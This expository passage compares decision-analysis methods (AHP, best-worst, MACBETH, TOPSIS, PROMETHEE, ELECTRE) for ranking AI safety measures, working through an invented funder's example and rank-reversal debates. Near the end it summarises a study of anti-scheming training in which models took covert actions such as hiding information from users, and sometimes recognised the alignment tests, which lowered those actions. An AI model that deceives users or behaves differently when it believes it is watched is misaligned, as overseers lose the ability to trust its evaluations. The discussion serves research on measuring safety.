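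With only three measures the method saves no questions, but it gives slightly different priorities. For expert 1, the largest error is smallest, at 0.354, when the priorities are 0.544 for audits, 0.331 for interpretability research and 0.125 for incident reporting. These priorities imply ratios of 1.65, 2.65 and 4.35, where the expert said 2, 3 and 4. This calculation changes each answer by the same amount, rather than by the same factor as the row geometric mean did, so it treats an error of 0.35 as equally serious in an answer of 2 and an answer of 4. Rezaei argues that limiting the largest error stops the calculation from fitting one answer very badly to fit the others well.

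The resulting priorities can contradict the expert's choice of best and worst. Csató cites a simulation in which this happened in about 15% of cases with the 2015 calculation and about 1% with a linear version that Rezaei published a year later. The simulation produced no such case for logarithmic least squares, but Csató constructed one with six options. In his example, the expert names option 1 as the best and scores the preference for it over every other option as 2, but scores the preference for option 2 over the worst option as 9. Option 2 gets a priority of 0.278, higher than option 1's 0.265.

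These answers are strange because the expert prefers option 2 to the worst option far more strongly than they prefer option 1 to the worst, though option 1 is supposedly better. Csató proves that logarithmic least squares avoids the problem for up to 26 options on the 1 to 9 scale if no other option ties with the best or the worst and no stated preference is stronger than that for the best over the worst. This guarantee doesn't cover a list of 27 measures, but the method may still avoid the problem there.

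In Rezaei's 2015 experiment, the best-worst method did better than the AHP on consistency and on how closely the priorities matched the answers. Some of that advantage may come from asking fewer overlapping questions, which gives an expert fewer chances to contradict herself. A bigger concern for AI safety is that every answer involves either the measure the expert named best or the one she named worst. If she overestimates interpretability research and names it best, she will repeat that mistake in about half of her answers.

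### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Tsyganok and colleagues used simulations to test whether other sets of pairs are more robust to expert errors. They compared the best-worst design with two others that also start from a rough ranking. In the *top-two* design, the expert compares every item with the best and the second best. In the *maximum-difference* design, which the team had developed, the expert starts with the pair farthest apart in the ranking, then moves to pairs one rank closer, and so on. With seven items, each design used 11 of the 21 possible comparisons.

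The simulation started from known priorities, such as 9, 5, 2.1, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1 and 1 before rescaling, and the perfectly consistent answers they imply. The researchers distorted those answers by up to 30%, recalculated the priorities and recorded the largest percentage change in any item's priority. They used a search algorithm to find the most damaging distortions, so their results describe the worst case.

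To model expert error, they multiplied or divided each answer by

1 + αε + (1 − α)ε/d

Here ε is the maximum error, d is the number of ranks between the two items, and α is a number from 0 to 1. When α is 1, every answer can be wrong by the same percentage. When α is 0, the possible error shrinks as d grows, so with ε at 30%, the comparison of two neighbours could be off by 30%, but the comparison of first with seventh by only 5%.

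The most stable design depended on this assumption and on how far apart the true priorities were:

| Does error shrink with rank distance? | Most stable, priorities from 9 to 1 | Most stable, priorities from 4 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No (α = 1) | Top-two | Top-two |
| Moderately (α = 0.5) | Top-two | Maximum difference |
| Strongly (α = 0) | Maximum difference | Maximum difference |

Maximum difference performs best when errors shrink with distance, because it favours distant pairs, which are then the most accurately judged. Tsyganok and colleagues prefer it because one of their earlier experiments suggested that experts do make smaller errors on distant pairs. They acknowledge that a 1957 study of how people judge length, duration and area pointed to a slightly different pattern, with the largest errors in the middle of the range.

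It is unclear whether AI safety experts make errors of this kind. People rarely mistake the longest rod for the shortest, but an expert who wrongly believes that attackers can't bypass a safeguard may rank it near the top when it belongs near the bottom. Distant comparisons would then be no more reliable than close ones, which is more like the case where top-two did best. The team also simulated only lists of five and seven items, so its results are weak guidance for a list of 27.

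### Categories of difference

Another method, MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), makes the task easier by asking for less in each answer. The expert judges the difference in attractiveness between two options by choosing one of seven categories: no difference, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. The analyst then uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities, to look for scores in which every difference in a higher category is larger than every difference in a lower one, so nobody has to assume that "strong" means five times as much.

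Suppose expert 1 called the difference between A and B weak, between B and C moderate, and between A and C strong. If C scores 0 and A scores 100, B's score can be anywhere between 50 and 100, because the gap between B and C has to be larger than the gap between A and B. The software proposes a score, and the expert can adjust it within that range.

MACBETH produces an interval scale. This suits people who judge differences even when asked for ratios, as the experiments Veit described suggest they may. The funder can't meaningfully divide interval-scale scores by cost, but could fix this by adding "fund nothing" to the list and setting its score to zero. Each score would then measure the improvement over doing nothing.

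### Keeping the order of the answers

MACBETH's developers also object to the way the AHP calculates priorities. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, published in 2008, propose a condition of order preservation. If an expert prefers option 1 to option 2 more strongly than option 3 to option 4, the ratio of the first two priorities should be larger than the ratio of the last two, whenever some set of priorities can achieve this for all the answers. They show that the principal eigenvector can break this condition with only four options:

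| Comparison | Stated answer | Ratio from the eigenvector | Ratio from their alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 4 | 9.5 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 over 4 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 over 4 | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
| 1 over 3 | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| 2 over 3 | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 1 over 2 | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The expert prefers option 3 to option 4 more strongly than option 1 to option 3, but the eigenvector priorities (0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041) reverse the order of those two preferences. Priorities of 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 would keep all six preferences in the expert's order. The consistency ratio is 0.05, so an analyst who followed the usual rule would not ask the expert to reconsider. In another example, no set of priorities could preserve the order, yet the consistency ratio was even lower, at 0.03.

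Korhonen (2008), in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, replies that an expert's other answers also provide information about a pair. The expert prefers option 1 to option 4 by a factor of 9.5 and option 1 to option 3 by a factor of 4, which implies that option 3 beats option 4 by a factor of about 2.4. The answers involving option 2 imply a factor of 2.2. Both are far below the 5 that the expert stated directly, so it is reasonable for the priorities to give a ratio in between. Korhonen also estimated the priorities by regression and found the same reversal, so the eigenvector isn't the cause.

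Garuti Anderlini, Salomon and Spencer González make a similar case in *A Systemic Rebuttal to the Criticism of Using the Eigenvector*. They ask why an expert's initial answers should constrain the result when those answers may be mistaken. They suspect that the condition reflects what MACBETH's own method needs, since a linear program may have no solution if the answers conflict.

Korhonen is right that contradictory answers can't all be kept, but if a calculation simply averages them, the expert doesn't find out that they conflict. When an analyst finds an order violation, they could ask the expert to resolve it. Here, they would show the expert that the 5 conflicts with the other answers and ask which of them to change. Both sets of priorities rank the options 1, 2, 3, 4, so in this example the dispute matters only to a funder who uses the ratios.

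### Treating answers as noisy data

The methods above give each measure a number without a margin of error. Statistical models supply one by treating each answer as an observation that includes some random error. The best known is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It uses only which item a judge preferred, not by how much. Each item has a positive strength s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

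P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, judges should prefer A 75% of the time. The analyst finds the strengths that make the judges' choices most probable, and does not need data on every pair.

A Bradley-Terry strength reflects how often judges prefer an item, which can be very different from how much better they think it is. Suppose 100 experts compare audits with incident reporting, and all of them think audits are slightly better. Audits win every comparison, so the estimated ratio of strengths is infinite. If instead 50 experts think audits are vastly better and the other 50 think reporting is slightly better, the estimated strengths are equal.

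Graded answers can supply the missing information. One extension of the model treats the grades as ordered categories, separated by cut-points on the scale of differences between the items' log strengths. Small differences usually produce "slightly better" and large ones "much better". The analyst estimates the cut-points from the answers instead of assuming in advance how large a difference each grade represents.

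A related approach treats the answers as numbers. Korhonen describes a regression in which b is the logarithm of an item's priority, up to a constant:

log(answer for A over B) = b(A) − b(B) + error

This method gives the same priorities as the row geometric mean when the set of answers is complete. It also works when some comparisons are missing and provides standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary with different random errors.

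In the invented example, the regression estimates that expert 1 prefers audits to interpretability research by a factor of 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 20. The interval is wide because fitting the priorities uses up two of the three answers, leaving only one for estimating the size of the errors. If the answers contain random error, we can't tell from these three which of the two measures expert 1 favours, even though their consistency ratio is an excellent 0.016.

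More answers would narrow the interval, but they would reduce only random error. The regression's standard errors also assume that the errors are independent and equally variable. If experts have all read the same misleading study, asking more of them will make a wrong estimate look more certain.

### Preferred and safer are different questions

More answers also won't help if the analyst asks the wrong question. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined this problem in medicine, using 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries chose the better of two answers to a clinical question. Clinicians also rated answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, with −1 or below marking a clinically meaningful failure. The researchers ranked the models by preference with the Bradley-Terry model and compared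 that ranking with the failure rates:

| Model | Preference score (95% interval) | Failure rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.91) | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 (0.65 to 0.82) | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 (0.28 to 0.53) | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 (−0.70 to −0.37) | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 (−0.82 to −0.61) | 15.7% |

The intervals for the top two models overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of the third. Yet the most preferred model had the highest failure rate, and the second least preferred had one of the lowest. Across the 12 models with published scores, preference and failure on harmlessness are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). Elhassan and colleagues print a much stronger correlation of −0.61 on their chart, but calculating it from their table of results does not give that value.

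As the researchers acknowledge, this comparison between models is unfair because the models did not all face the same cases. Some had to interpret images such as heart traces, on which failure rates were very high. Better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The preferred answer scored worse on harmlessness in 4% of these, and the two answers tied in 42%.

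The preferred answer was therefore the safer one in 54% of comparisons, or about 93% of those where the clinician saw any difference in harmlessness. Preference agreed with safety much more often than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians may have adjusted their ratings to match their choices. Preference is a poor guide to safety when clinicians see no difference in it, because they still choose an answer for some other reason, and that choice counts just as much in the ranking.

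Length and presentation seem to be among those reasons. Preferred answers tended to be longer, and a statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better (fit score 0.588) than one that used only accuracy and harmlessness (0.551). Using all the features raised the score to 0.731. These results show that the clinicians' preferences reflected more than safety. They do not prove that style misled the clinicians, because the gap between the first two scores is small and completeness can matter clinically.

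Experts who compare AI safety measures could have the same problem. If an analyst asks which of two measures is "better" or "more important", an expert may favour the one that is more familiar, easier to adopt or closer to the expert's own research. A more precise question would specify the harm, the period and the budget. For example, the analyst could ask which measure would prevent more deaths from AI-assisted attacks over the next five years if the funder spent $2 million on it. Some experts will say they don't know, and the analyst should record that instead of pressing them for a number.

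## Combining several criteria into one order

In the invented example, Expert 1 thinks audits reduce risk the most, but incident reporting costs half as much. The funder cares about both risk reduction and cost, so it has to combine them to get a single ranking. Analysts have several methods for this, which can produce different rankings because they vary in how far they let a good result on one criterion make up for a poor result on another.

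### The weighted sum

In a weighted sum, the analyst multiplies a measure's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. With w for weights and s for scores, the total for audits is

total(A) = w(risk) × s(A, risk) + w(cost) × s(A, cost)

The AHP carries out its synthesis step in the same way, with priorities as the scores.

The funder already has priorities for risk reduction, but has to convert the costs so that a higher number is better. One way is to take the inverse of each cost. The inverses of 2, 4 and 1 (in millions of dollars) are 0.5, 0.25 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 1.75 gives scores that add to 1:

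| Expert 1 (invented) | Risk reduction | Inverse cost | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: audits | 0.558 | 0.286 | 0.422 |
| B: interpretability research | 0.320 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| C: incident reporting | 0.122 | 0.571 | 0.347 |

Audits come first, incident reporting second and interpretability research third. Audits are cheaper than interpretability research and, in expert 1's opinion, also reduce more risk, so they rank above it whatever the weights. Analysts say that audits *dominate* interpretability research. Looking for dominated options first can settle part of the order without having to choose weights.

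Scoring by inverse cost makes the first extra million dollars count four times as much as each of the next two. Going from $1 million to $2 million lowers the score by 0.286, but going from $2 million to $4 million lowers it by only 0.143. Few funders value money that way, and a straight-line scale instead counts each extra million equally. It gives the cheapest measure 100, the most expensive 0 and the others points in proportion, so incident reporting scores 100, audits 67 and interpretability research 0.

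### What a weight means

Even equal weights commit the funder to a particular trade-off. On a straight-line scale for risk reduction, audits score 100, interpretability research 45 and incident reporting 0. If risk reduction and cost have the same weight, going from the worst measure to the best on risk reduction is worth as much as going from the most expensive measure to the cheapest, which saves $3 million. A funder who would pay only $1 million for that improvement in risk reduction should give cost three times the weight of risk reduction. Audits and incident reporting would then tie, as they should, because audits deliver that improvement for $1 million more.

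A *swing weight* reflects how much the swing from worst to best on a criterion matters. The UK government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), describes how to obtain one. Participants pick the criterion whose swing matters most to them and give it 100. They then compare each of the other swings with it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

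The guidance warns against weighting criteria by importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car cares a lot about safety, but safety should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, because it can't help them choose. The same applies to AI safety measures. If every measure on the list reduces risk by about the same amount and the costs run from $1 million to $50 million, cost should decide the order, even though an expert would probably say, if asked, that risk reduction matters more.

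Swing weights can also show whether a measure is worth its cost. Suppose that expert 1's priorities are true ratios and the funder would pay $3 million to go from incident reporting's risk reduction to that of audits. The two priorities differ by 0.436, so the whole risk reduction from audits is worth about $3.8 million, well above their cost of $2 million. Incident reporting ranks second, but its risk reduction is worth only about $0.8 million and it costs $1 million, so by the funder's own trade-off it isn't worth funding.

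### Dividing benefit by cost

The funder could avoid weights by dividing each measure's risk reduction by its cost. This gives 0.279 per million dollars for audits and 0.122 for incident reporting, as before, and 0.080 for interpretability research. The order is the same as in the weighted sum, but the calculation no longer depends on how much the funder values safety relative to money.

The ratios need a benefit scale with a true zero, and they don't show whether even the best measure is worth its price. They can also favour very small projects. A measure that cost $10,000 and had a priority of 0.01 on the same scale would score 1.0 per million, over three times as much as audits, while removing hardly any risk. Ranking it first does no harm if the funder buys it and then moves down the list, but the measure would be a poor choice for a funder who can pick only one.

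The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) also keeps cost out of the scoring. Analysts first combine the benefits into one number and compare it with cost only when they review the results. A funder who includes cost in the weighted sum and then divides the total by cost counts cost twice.

### Multiplying ratings

Risk analysts often multiply two ratings, such as severity from 1 to 5 and likelihood from 1 to 5, and rank hazards by the product. One of the surveys of AI safety measures discussed later combines importance and tractability in a similar way. But the resulting order can depend on where the scale starts.

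Suppose that one hazard has a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1, and another has 2 on both scales. The products are 5 and 4, so the first hazard ranks higher. If the analyst numbers the same levels from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, and the second ranks higher. For a severity s and a likelihood l, the new product is

(s − 1)(l − 1) = sl − (s + l) + 1

Renumbering therefore subtracts the sum of the two ratings, 6 for the first hazard and 4 for the second. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would avoid this, because renumbering would lower every total by 2.

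Multiplying makes sense for quantities with a true zero. For example, the probability of an accident times the number of deaths it would cause gives the expected number of deaths. But a likelihood rating of 4 seldom means twice the probability of a rating of 2. If each level stands for roughly ten times the level below, the ratings are roughly logarithmic, and adding them gives a better guide to expected harm than multiplying them.

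### Distance from an ideal

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) ranks options by how close they come to an imaginary perfect one. The analyst multiplies each score by its criterion's weight, then builds an ideal option from the best value on every criterion and an anti-ideal option from the worst values. If v(i,j) is the weighted score of option i on criterion j, and v⁺(j) and v⁻(j) are the best and worst values, the two distances are

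S⁺(i) = √Σ(v(i,j) − v⁺(j))² and S⁻(i) = √Σ(v(i,j) − v⁻(j))²

The analyst ranks the options by *relative closeness*, which is 1 for the ideal and 0 for the anti-ideal:

closeness(i) = S⁻(i) / (S⁻(i) + S⁺(i))

With equal weights, applying this method to the straight-line scores puts audits first at 0.78, incident reporting second at 0.50 and interpretability research third at 0.28. Incident reporting gets exactly 0.50 because it is best on cost and worst on risk reduction.

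Like a weighted sum, TOPSIS lets a strong score on one criterion offset a weak score on another. In a weighted sum, a ten-point gain on cost always offsets the same loss on risk reduction. In TOPSIS the size of that loss varies, because squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small gaps with the same total. It's hard to explain to a funder why the value of a dollar should depend on a measure's distance from a hypothetical option.

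### Outranking

Letting a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another can be a bad idea when one criterion is a safety limit. For example, a scheme for publishing detailed incident reports might be very cheap but teach attackers how to get around safeguards. In a weighted sum, a low enough cost could make up for that danger. *Outranking* methods limit this offsetting by comparing options in pairs, one criterion at a time, and checking whether the case for preferring one to the other is strong enough.

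In PROMETHEE (Preference Ranking Organisation Method for Enrichment Evaluation), the analyst chooses a *preference function* for each criterion. It turns the advantage of option a over option b into a number P between 0 (no preference) and 1 (full preference). The analyst adds these up with the weights and averages over the other options, of which there are m − 1:

π(a,b) = Σ w(j) × P(j; a,b)

φ⁺(a) = the average of π(a,x) over the other options x

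φ⁻(a) = the average of π(x,a) over the other options x

φ(a) = φ⁺(a) − φ⁻(a)

Options are ranked by *net flow*, φ, from highest to lowest. Suppose the criteria have equal weights and the preference function is the simplest one, which gives 1 for any advantage. Audits beat interpretability research on both criteria, and beat incident reporting on one but lose to it on the other. The net flow for audits is therefore 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. Incident reporting gets 0 and interpretability research gets −0.5.

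In PROMETHEE, a strong score on one criterion can still offset a weak score on another, but only to a limited extent, because increasing an advantage has no further effect once P reaches 1. The analyst can also set a threshold and ignore differences below it, which is useful when the scores are too rough to separate close options.

ELECTRE, a family of methods that began with the French mathematician Bernard Roy in the 1960s, can rule out offsetting altogether. In the simplest version, the analyst calculates two numbers for each pair:

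- concordance(a,b) is the total weight of the criteria on which a is at least as good as b.
- discordance(a,b) is the largest amount by which b beats a on any one criterion, as a share of that criterion's range.

Option a outranks option b if concordance reaches one threshold and discordance stays under another. The second threshold works as a veto, since one serious failing can stop a from outranking b even if a is better on everything else. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal weights, audits outrank interpretability research, but neither audits nor incident reporting outranks the other because each is better on criteria carrying only half the weight. ELECTRE would leave the funder with two candidates and no order between them, which is frustrating but arguably more honest than ranking them on a score difference of a few hundredths.

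The Government Analysis Function cautions that outranking methods give only an order, not an amount of benefit to compare with cost. It suggests a simpler way to prevent unacceptable trade-offs by setting a minimum standard on each criterion and removing any option that fails one before calculating a weighted sum. For the incident reports, the funder could exclude any scheme that would give attackers usable instructions, then rank the rest as usual.

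### Three methods on one gas terminal

Different methods can give different answers to the same problem (Wang and Triantaphyllou, 2008). In *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methodologies Applied to Hazard and Operability Studies in High-Hazard Industries*, Banu, Hoseyni and Cordiner (2025) found this when they used AHP, TOPSIS and PROMETHEE to prioritise hazard controls for a hypothetical gas terminal in Australia. The 20 recommended controls, including alarms, automatic shutdowns and pipe inspections, came from a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design. Engineers usually rank such recommendations by remaining risk, calculated as severity times likelihood, but eight of the 20 tied.

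The researchers compared the recommendations in pairs to get AHP priorities, then fed those priorities into the other two methods. The results for five of the recommendations were:

| Recommendation | Rank by AHP priority | AHP rank in the paper's final comparison | TOPSIS rank | PROMETHEE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: shutdown on high level in the first vessel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 4: inspection of ageing pipe | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
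| 2: pressure-triggered shutdown | 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| 18: alarm on the reboiler's steam supply | 18 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 13: low-level alarm on the reflux drum | 19 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

AHP, TOPSIS and PROMETHEE should have produced the same order, despite the apparently large effect of the choice of method, because risk reduction was the only criterion and there was nothing to trade off. With one criterion, TOPSIS only rescales the scores, and its order for all 20 recommendations is identical to the order of the AHP priorities. The final comparison lists different AHP ranks, which don't match the priorities that Banu and colleagues report. PROMETHEE should also have kept the order, because any preference function that rises with the size of an advantage favours the higher score.

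The PROMETHEE order went wrong because nearly every preference value in the paper equals 1 divided by the difference between two rescaled scores, so smaller leads get larger values. Recommendation 18 beat recommendation 13 by about a thousandth of the scale and got 723, while recommendation 1 beat its nearest rival by more than half the scale and got 1.8. Dividing by tiny differences also spread the results widely, from 495 to −906. Because of this spread, Banu and colleagues suggest PROMETHEE for recommendations with similar scores, but the spread is no evidence that the method separates close options well.

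The AHP step also has a problem. The researchers' first answers had a consistency ratio of 70%. Although they considered these answers appropriate, they weakened many of them until the ratio fell to 9%, which cut the top priority from 0.29 to 0.12. Their working multiplies each answer by the priority of the item in its row instead of the item in its column. The resulting eigenvalue is just the average of the row totals, which can make consistent answers look contradictory. For example, if an expert compares only two items and prefers one by a factor of 4, the rows add up to 5 and 1.25, which average 3.125. The correct eigenvalue is 2, because a single comparison can't be inconsistent.

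The correct ratio for the final answers is about 0.025, not 0.09. The same mistake probably inflated the original 70%, so the team may have weakened sound judgements to pass a faulty check. The study is therefore poor evidence about which method is best, but it shows why a funder should ask for the full working along with the ranking.

### Rank reversal

A correct calculation can still give a strange result. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of one option can change which of the original options comes first. Their example has three options and three equally weighted criteria. The options here have nothing to do with the funder's measures:

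| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total | Total after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | n/a | 0.29 |

The AHP turns each column into shares that add to 1. At first, B has 9/11 of criterion 1, 1/11 of criterion 2 and 9/18 of criterion 3, which average 0.47. Adding the copy of B raises the column totals from 11, 11 and 18 to 20, 12 and 27. B's share of criterion 1, where it is strong, falls from 0.82 to 0.45, but A's share of criterion 2, where A is strong, falls only from 0.82 to 0.75. A now ranks above B, although no one's judgment of either has changed.

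Adding a measure that isn't a copy of an existing one can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the funder in the invented example adds a fourth measure, D, which monitors data centres for dangerous training runs. It costs $20 million, and expert 1 thinks it reduces risk three times as much as audits. With the same equal weights and inverse costs, the totals are now 0.327 for D, 0.301 for incident reporting, 0.243 for audits and 0.129 for interpretability research. Audits used to rank above incident reporting and now rank below it, because D accounts for most of the total risk reduction but very little of the total inverse cost.

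This is a practical problem for AI safety, where people can divide the same work in many ways. One list might have a single entry for third-party audits, while another lists audits of models, security and company governance separately. If the AHP's totals depend on such choices, whoever draws up the list can influence the ranking without giving an opinion on any measure.

### The dispute over what reversal means

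Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that the AHP's rankings are arbitrary. He blamed the principle of hierarchic composition, which assumes that an analyst can weight the criteria without knowing how the options score on them. Nearly every published use of the AHP to rank options had relied on this assumption. To fix this, he proposed combining the AHP with multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis in which the weight of each criterion depends on the range of its scale.

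Belton and Gear's example shows what he meant. Before the copy is added, one point on criterion 1 is worth a third of 1/11. Afterwards it's worth a third of 1/20, so keeping the weights equal nearly halves its value. To keep the relative worth of a point on each criterion unchanged, the analyst has to change the weights to 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. The totals are then 0.31 for A and 0.32 for B, so B is ahead again by the same proportion as before.

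Saaty replied in the same issue of the journal with *An Exposition of the AHP in Reply to the Paper*. He and his colleagues later argued that reversal is legitimate in some cases, with the example of a woman buying a hat. She slightly prefers hat a to hat b, but the shop assistant then finds a second hat identical to a. She buys b because she doesn't want to meet someone in the same hat. Adding copies of an option can lower its value, so they think it's wrong to insist that the order must never change.

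The story shows that a copy can matter, but it doesn't justify the AHP's calculation. The woman cares about uniqueness, which she could include as a criterion. A funder may likewise think that a second, identical interpretability project would add little to the first. The AHP has no step for judging this, and it marks down a duplicated option by an amount that depends only on the column totals. The defence also doesn't cover measure D, because adding D reverses the order of audits and incident reporting even though D isn't a copy of either.

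Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas, who also replied to Dyer in 1990, made the better objection that multiattribute utility theory can reverse ranks too. If the options on the list set the ends of a 0 to 100 scale, adding the $20 million measure shrinks the gap between a $1 million cost and a $2 million cost from 33 points to 5. An analyst who kept the old weights would then treat a million dollars as worth much less than before. But swing weights depend explicitly on the range, so a careful analyst would ask for them again and the original order would survive, which means the objection counts more against careless use of the theory than against the theory itself.

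Other methods have the same weakness. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* lists rank reversals in TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and ELECTRE, and cites de Farias Aires and Ferreira's review of more than 130 publications on the subject, *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018). In TOPSIS, a new option can move the ideal or the anti-ideal. In PROMETHEE, each option's net flow is an average over all the others, so adding an option changes every average.

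### The ideal mode and its limits

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the column total. Saaty later adopted this as the *ideal mode* of the AHP. In their example, A gets 1/9, 1 and 8/9, which average 0.67, and B gets 1, 1/9 and 1, which average 0.70. Adding copies of B doesn't change the best score on any criterion, so B stays ahead of A.

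The remedy fails when a new option sets a new best score. In the invented example, the ideal mode originally gives audits 0.750, incident reporting 0.609 and interpretability research 0.411. Adding measure D, which scores three times the previous best on risk reduction, cuts the audits' score on that criterion from 1 to 0.33. The totals become 0.536 for incident reporting, 0.525 for D, 0.417 for audits and 0.220 for interpretability research, so audits fall from first place to third.

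Saaty and colleagues also address this by keeping the best scores from the first list as the standard and letting later options score above 1. D then gets 3 for risk reduction, and the totals are 1.525 for D, 0.750 for audits and 0.609 for incident reporting. The original options keep their order, but the ranking now depends on when D was added. Incident reporting would have ranked first if D had been on the first list, but it ranks third because D was added later, even though the costs and expert 1's opinions are the same in both cases.

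Multiplying the criteria instead of adding them would prevent these reversals. In a weighted product, the analyst raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so how two options compare depends only on the ratios between their own scores. With equal weights and inverse costs, this gives the same order as dividing benefit by cost, and adding D can't make incident reporting overtake audits. Saaty and colleagues correctly object that products give the wrong answer when the criteria are parts of a measurable total. If one measure prevents 10 deaths from cyberattacks and 10 from biological attacks, and another prevents 1 and 30, the second saves more lives, but the first has the larger product. It therefore makes sense to add the harms a measure prevents, then divide by cost.

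Removing a criterion can also reverse rankings. Suppose that harm has half the total weight, split equally between deaths and financial losses, and that every measure does equally well on financial losses. That criterion can't affect the order, but deleting it and rescaling the weights within harm raises the weight of deaths from 0.25 to 0.5. Saaty and colleagues advise keeping the criterion and scoring every measure zero on it. Swing weights avoid the problem because a criterion on which all measures perform equally gets no weight, and the weight of deaths depends on its own range.

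*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversal does not invalidate the method but makes it necessary to say where the method is suitable. A funder who has a fixed list and sets the weights after seeing the scores faces little risk of reversal. Lists of AI safety measures rarely stay fixed, so it would be safer to choose the ends of each scale independently of the list, which the Government Analysis Function calls a *global scale*. For example, the cost scale could run from nothing to $20 million, and the risk scale from no reduction to halving the expected deaths from a specified kind of attack. New measures within those limits could then join the list without changing the order of the old ones.

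## Putting measured effects and expert opinion on one scale

In the invented example, the cost scores come from financial accounts and the risk-reduction scores come from an expert, but the weighted sum adds them as if they were the same kind of number. Analysts can bring data into such a calculation in three ways, each of which involves some judgement about how much the data should count.

### Three ways to enter data

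The first is to use the measured ratios directly. Interpretability research costs $4 million and audits cost $2 million, so the analyst enters a cost preference of 2 for audits over interpretability research without asking an expert. These ratios can't contradict each other. The resulting priorities are the inverse-cost scores used earlier, which assume that half the cost is exactly twice as good.

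A *value function*, a rule for converting a measured amount into a score, avoids that assumption because its graph can be a curve. To draw one, the analyst might ask the funder which cost lies halfway in value between $1 million and $4 million. On a straight line the answer is $2.5 million, but suppose the funder says $3 million because it can absorb the first few million easily. With straight lines drawn between the three known points, audits now score 75 on cost instead of 67. The score rises even though the measured cost is the same, because it also depends on how much the funder values money.

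The third way is to show experts the data and then ask for graded comparisons as usual. Saaty and Tran (2007), in *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that even when measurements exist, someone must often judge their significance. This approach suits a trial that only partly applies to the decision, since an expert can allow for the differences. But the expert's answer mixes the data with everything else she believes. If an analyst asks her both before and after showing her the data, he can at least see how much the data changed her answer.

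### When the measurement is of something else

A study can precisely measure an effect other than the one the criterion names. One example is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published with OpenAI in September 2025. A model is scheming when it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then counted *covert actions*, such as hiding relevant information from the user, across a wide range of test situations.

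Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These figures measure behaviour in tests, but the criterion is harm prevented in real use, so a funder can't treat them as a 97% reduction in risk. Many covert actions would cause no harm, and the most harmful ones may be too rare to show up in tests.

The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the situations as alignment tests. The researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions less likely, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the fall in these actions.

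Suppose, for illustration, that the trained model recognised 90% of the tests and took no covert actions in them. An overall rate of 0.4% would then mean a rate of 4% in the other 10%, which the model thought were real. If the untrained model's rate was 13% whether or not it recognised the test, the true reduction would be 69% instead of 97%. It could be smaller still if the trained model recognised more of the tests.

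The study is still useful to a funder because it is much better evidence than an untested opinion that such training would work. But someone has to estimate how much of the measured effect would carry over to real use, so the score is opinion-based.

### Low, uncertain and missing scores

A measure can have a low score because good studies found little effect, an uncertain score because the studies are weak or experts can give only a wide range, or no score because nobody has assessed it. Spreadsheets make it easy to confuse these cases, since a blank cell often becomes a zero.

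Suppose nobody in the invented example had assessed incident reporting on risk reduction. With equal weights and the straight-line scores, audits total 83 and interpretability research 23. The place of incident reporting depends on what the analyst puts in the empty cell:

| Treatment of the missing score (invented example) | Total for incident reporting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Enter zero | 50 | Second |
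| Enter the average of the other two measures | 86 | First |
| Use the cost score alone | 100 | First |

None of these treatments adds information about incident reporting, yet two of them rank it first. It would be more honest to give its total as a range from 50 to 100 and work out what would change the order. Incident reporting overtakes audits only if its risk-reduction score is above 67, so the funder can ask an expert whether the score is that high before paying for anything.

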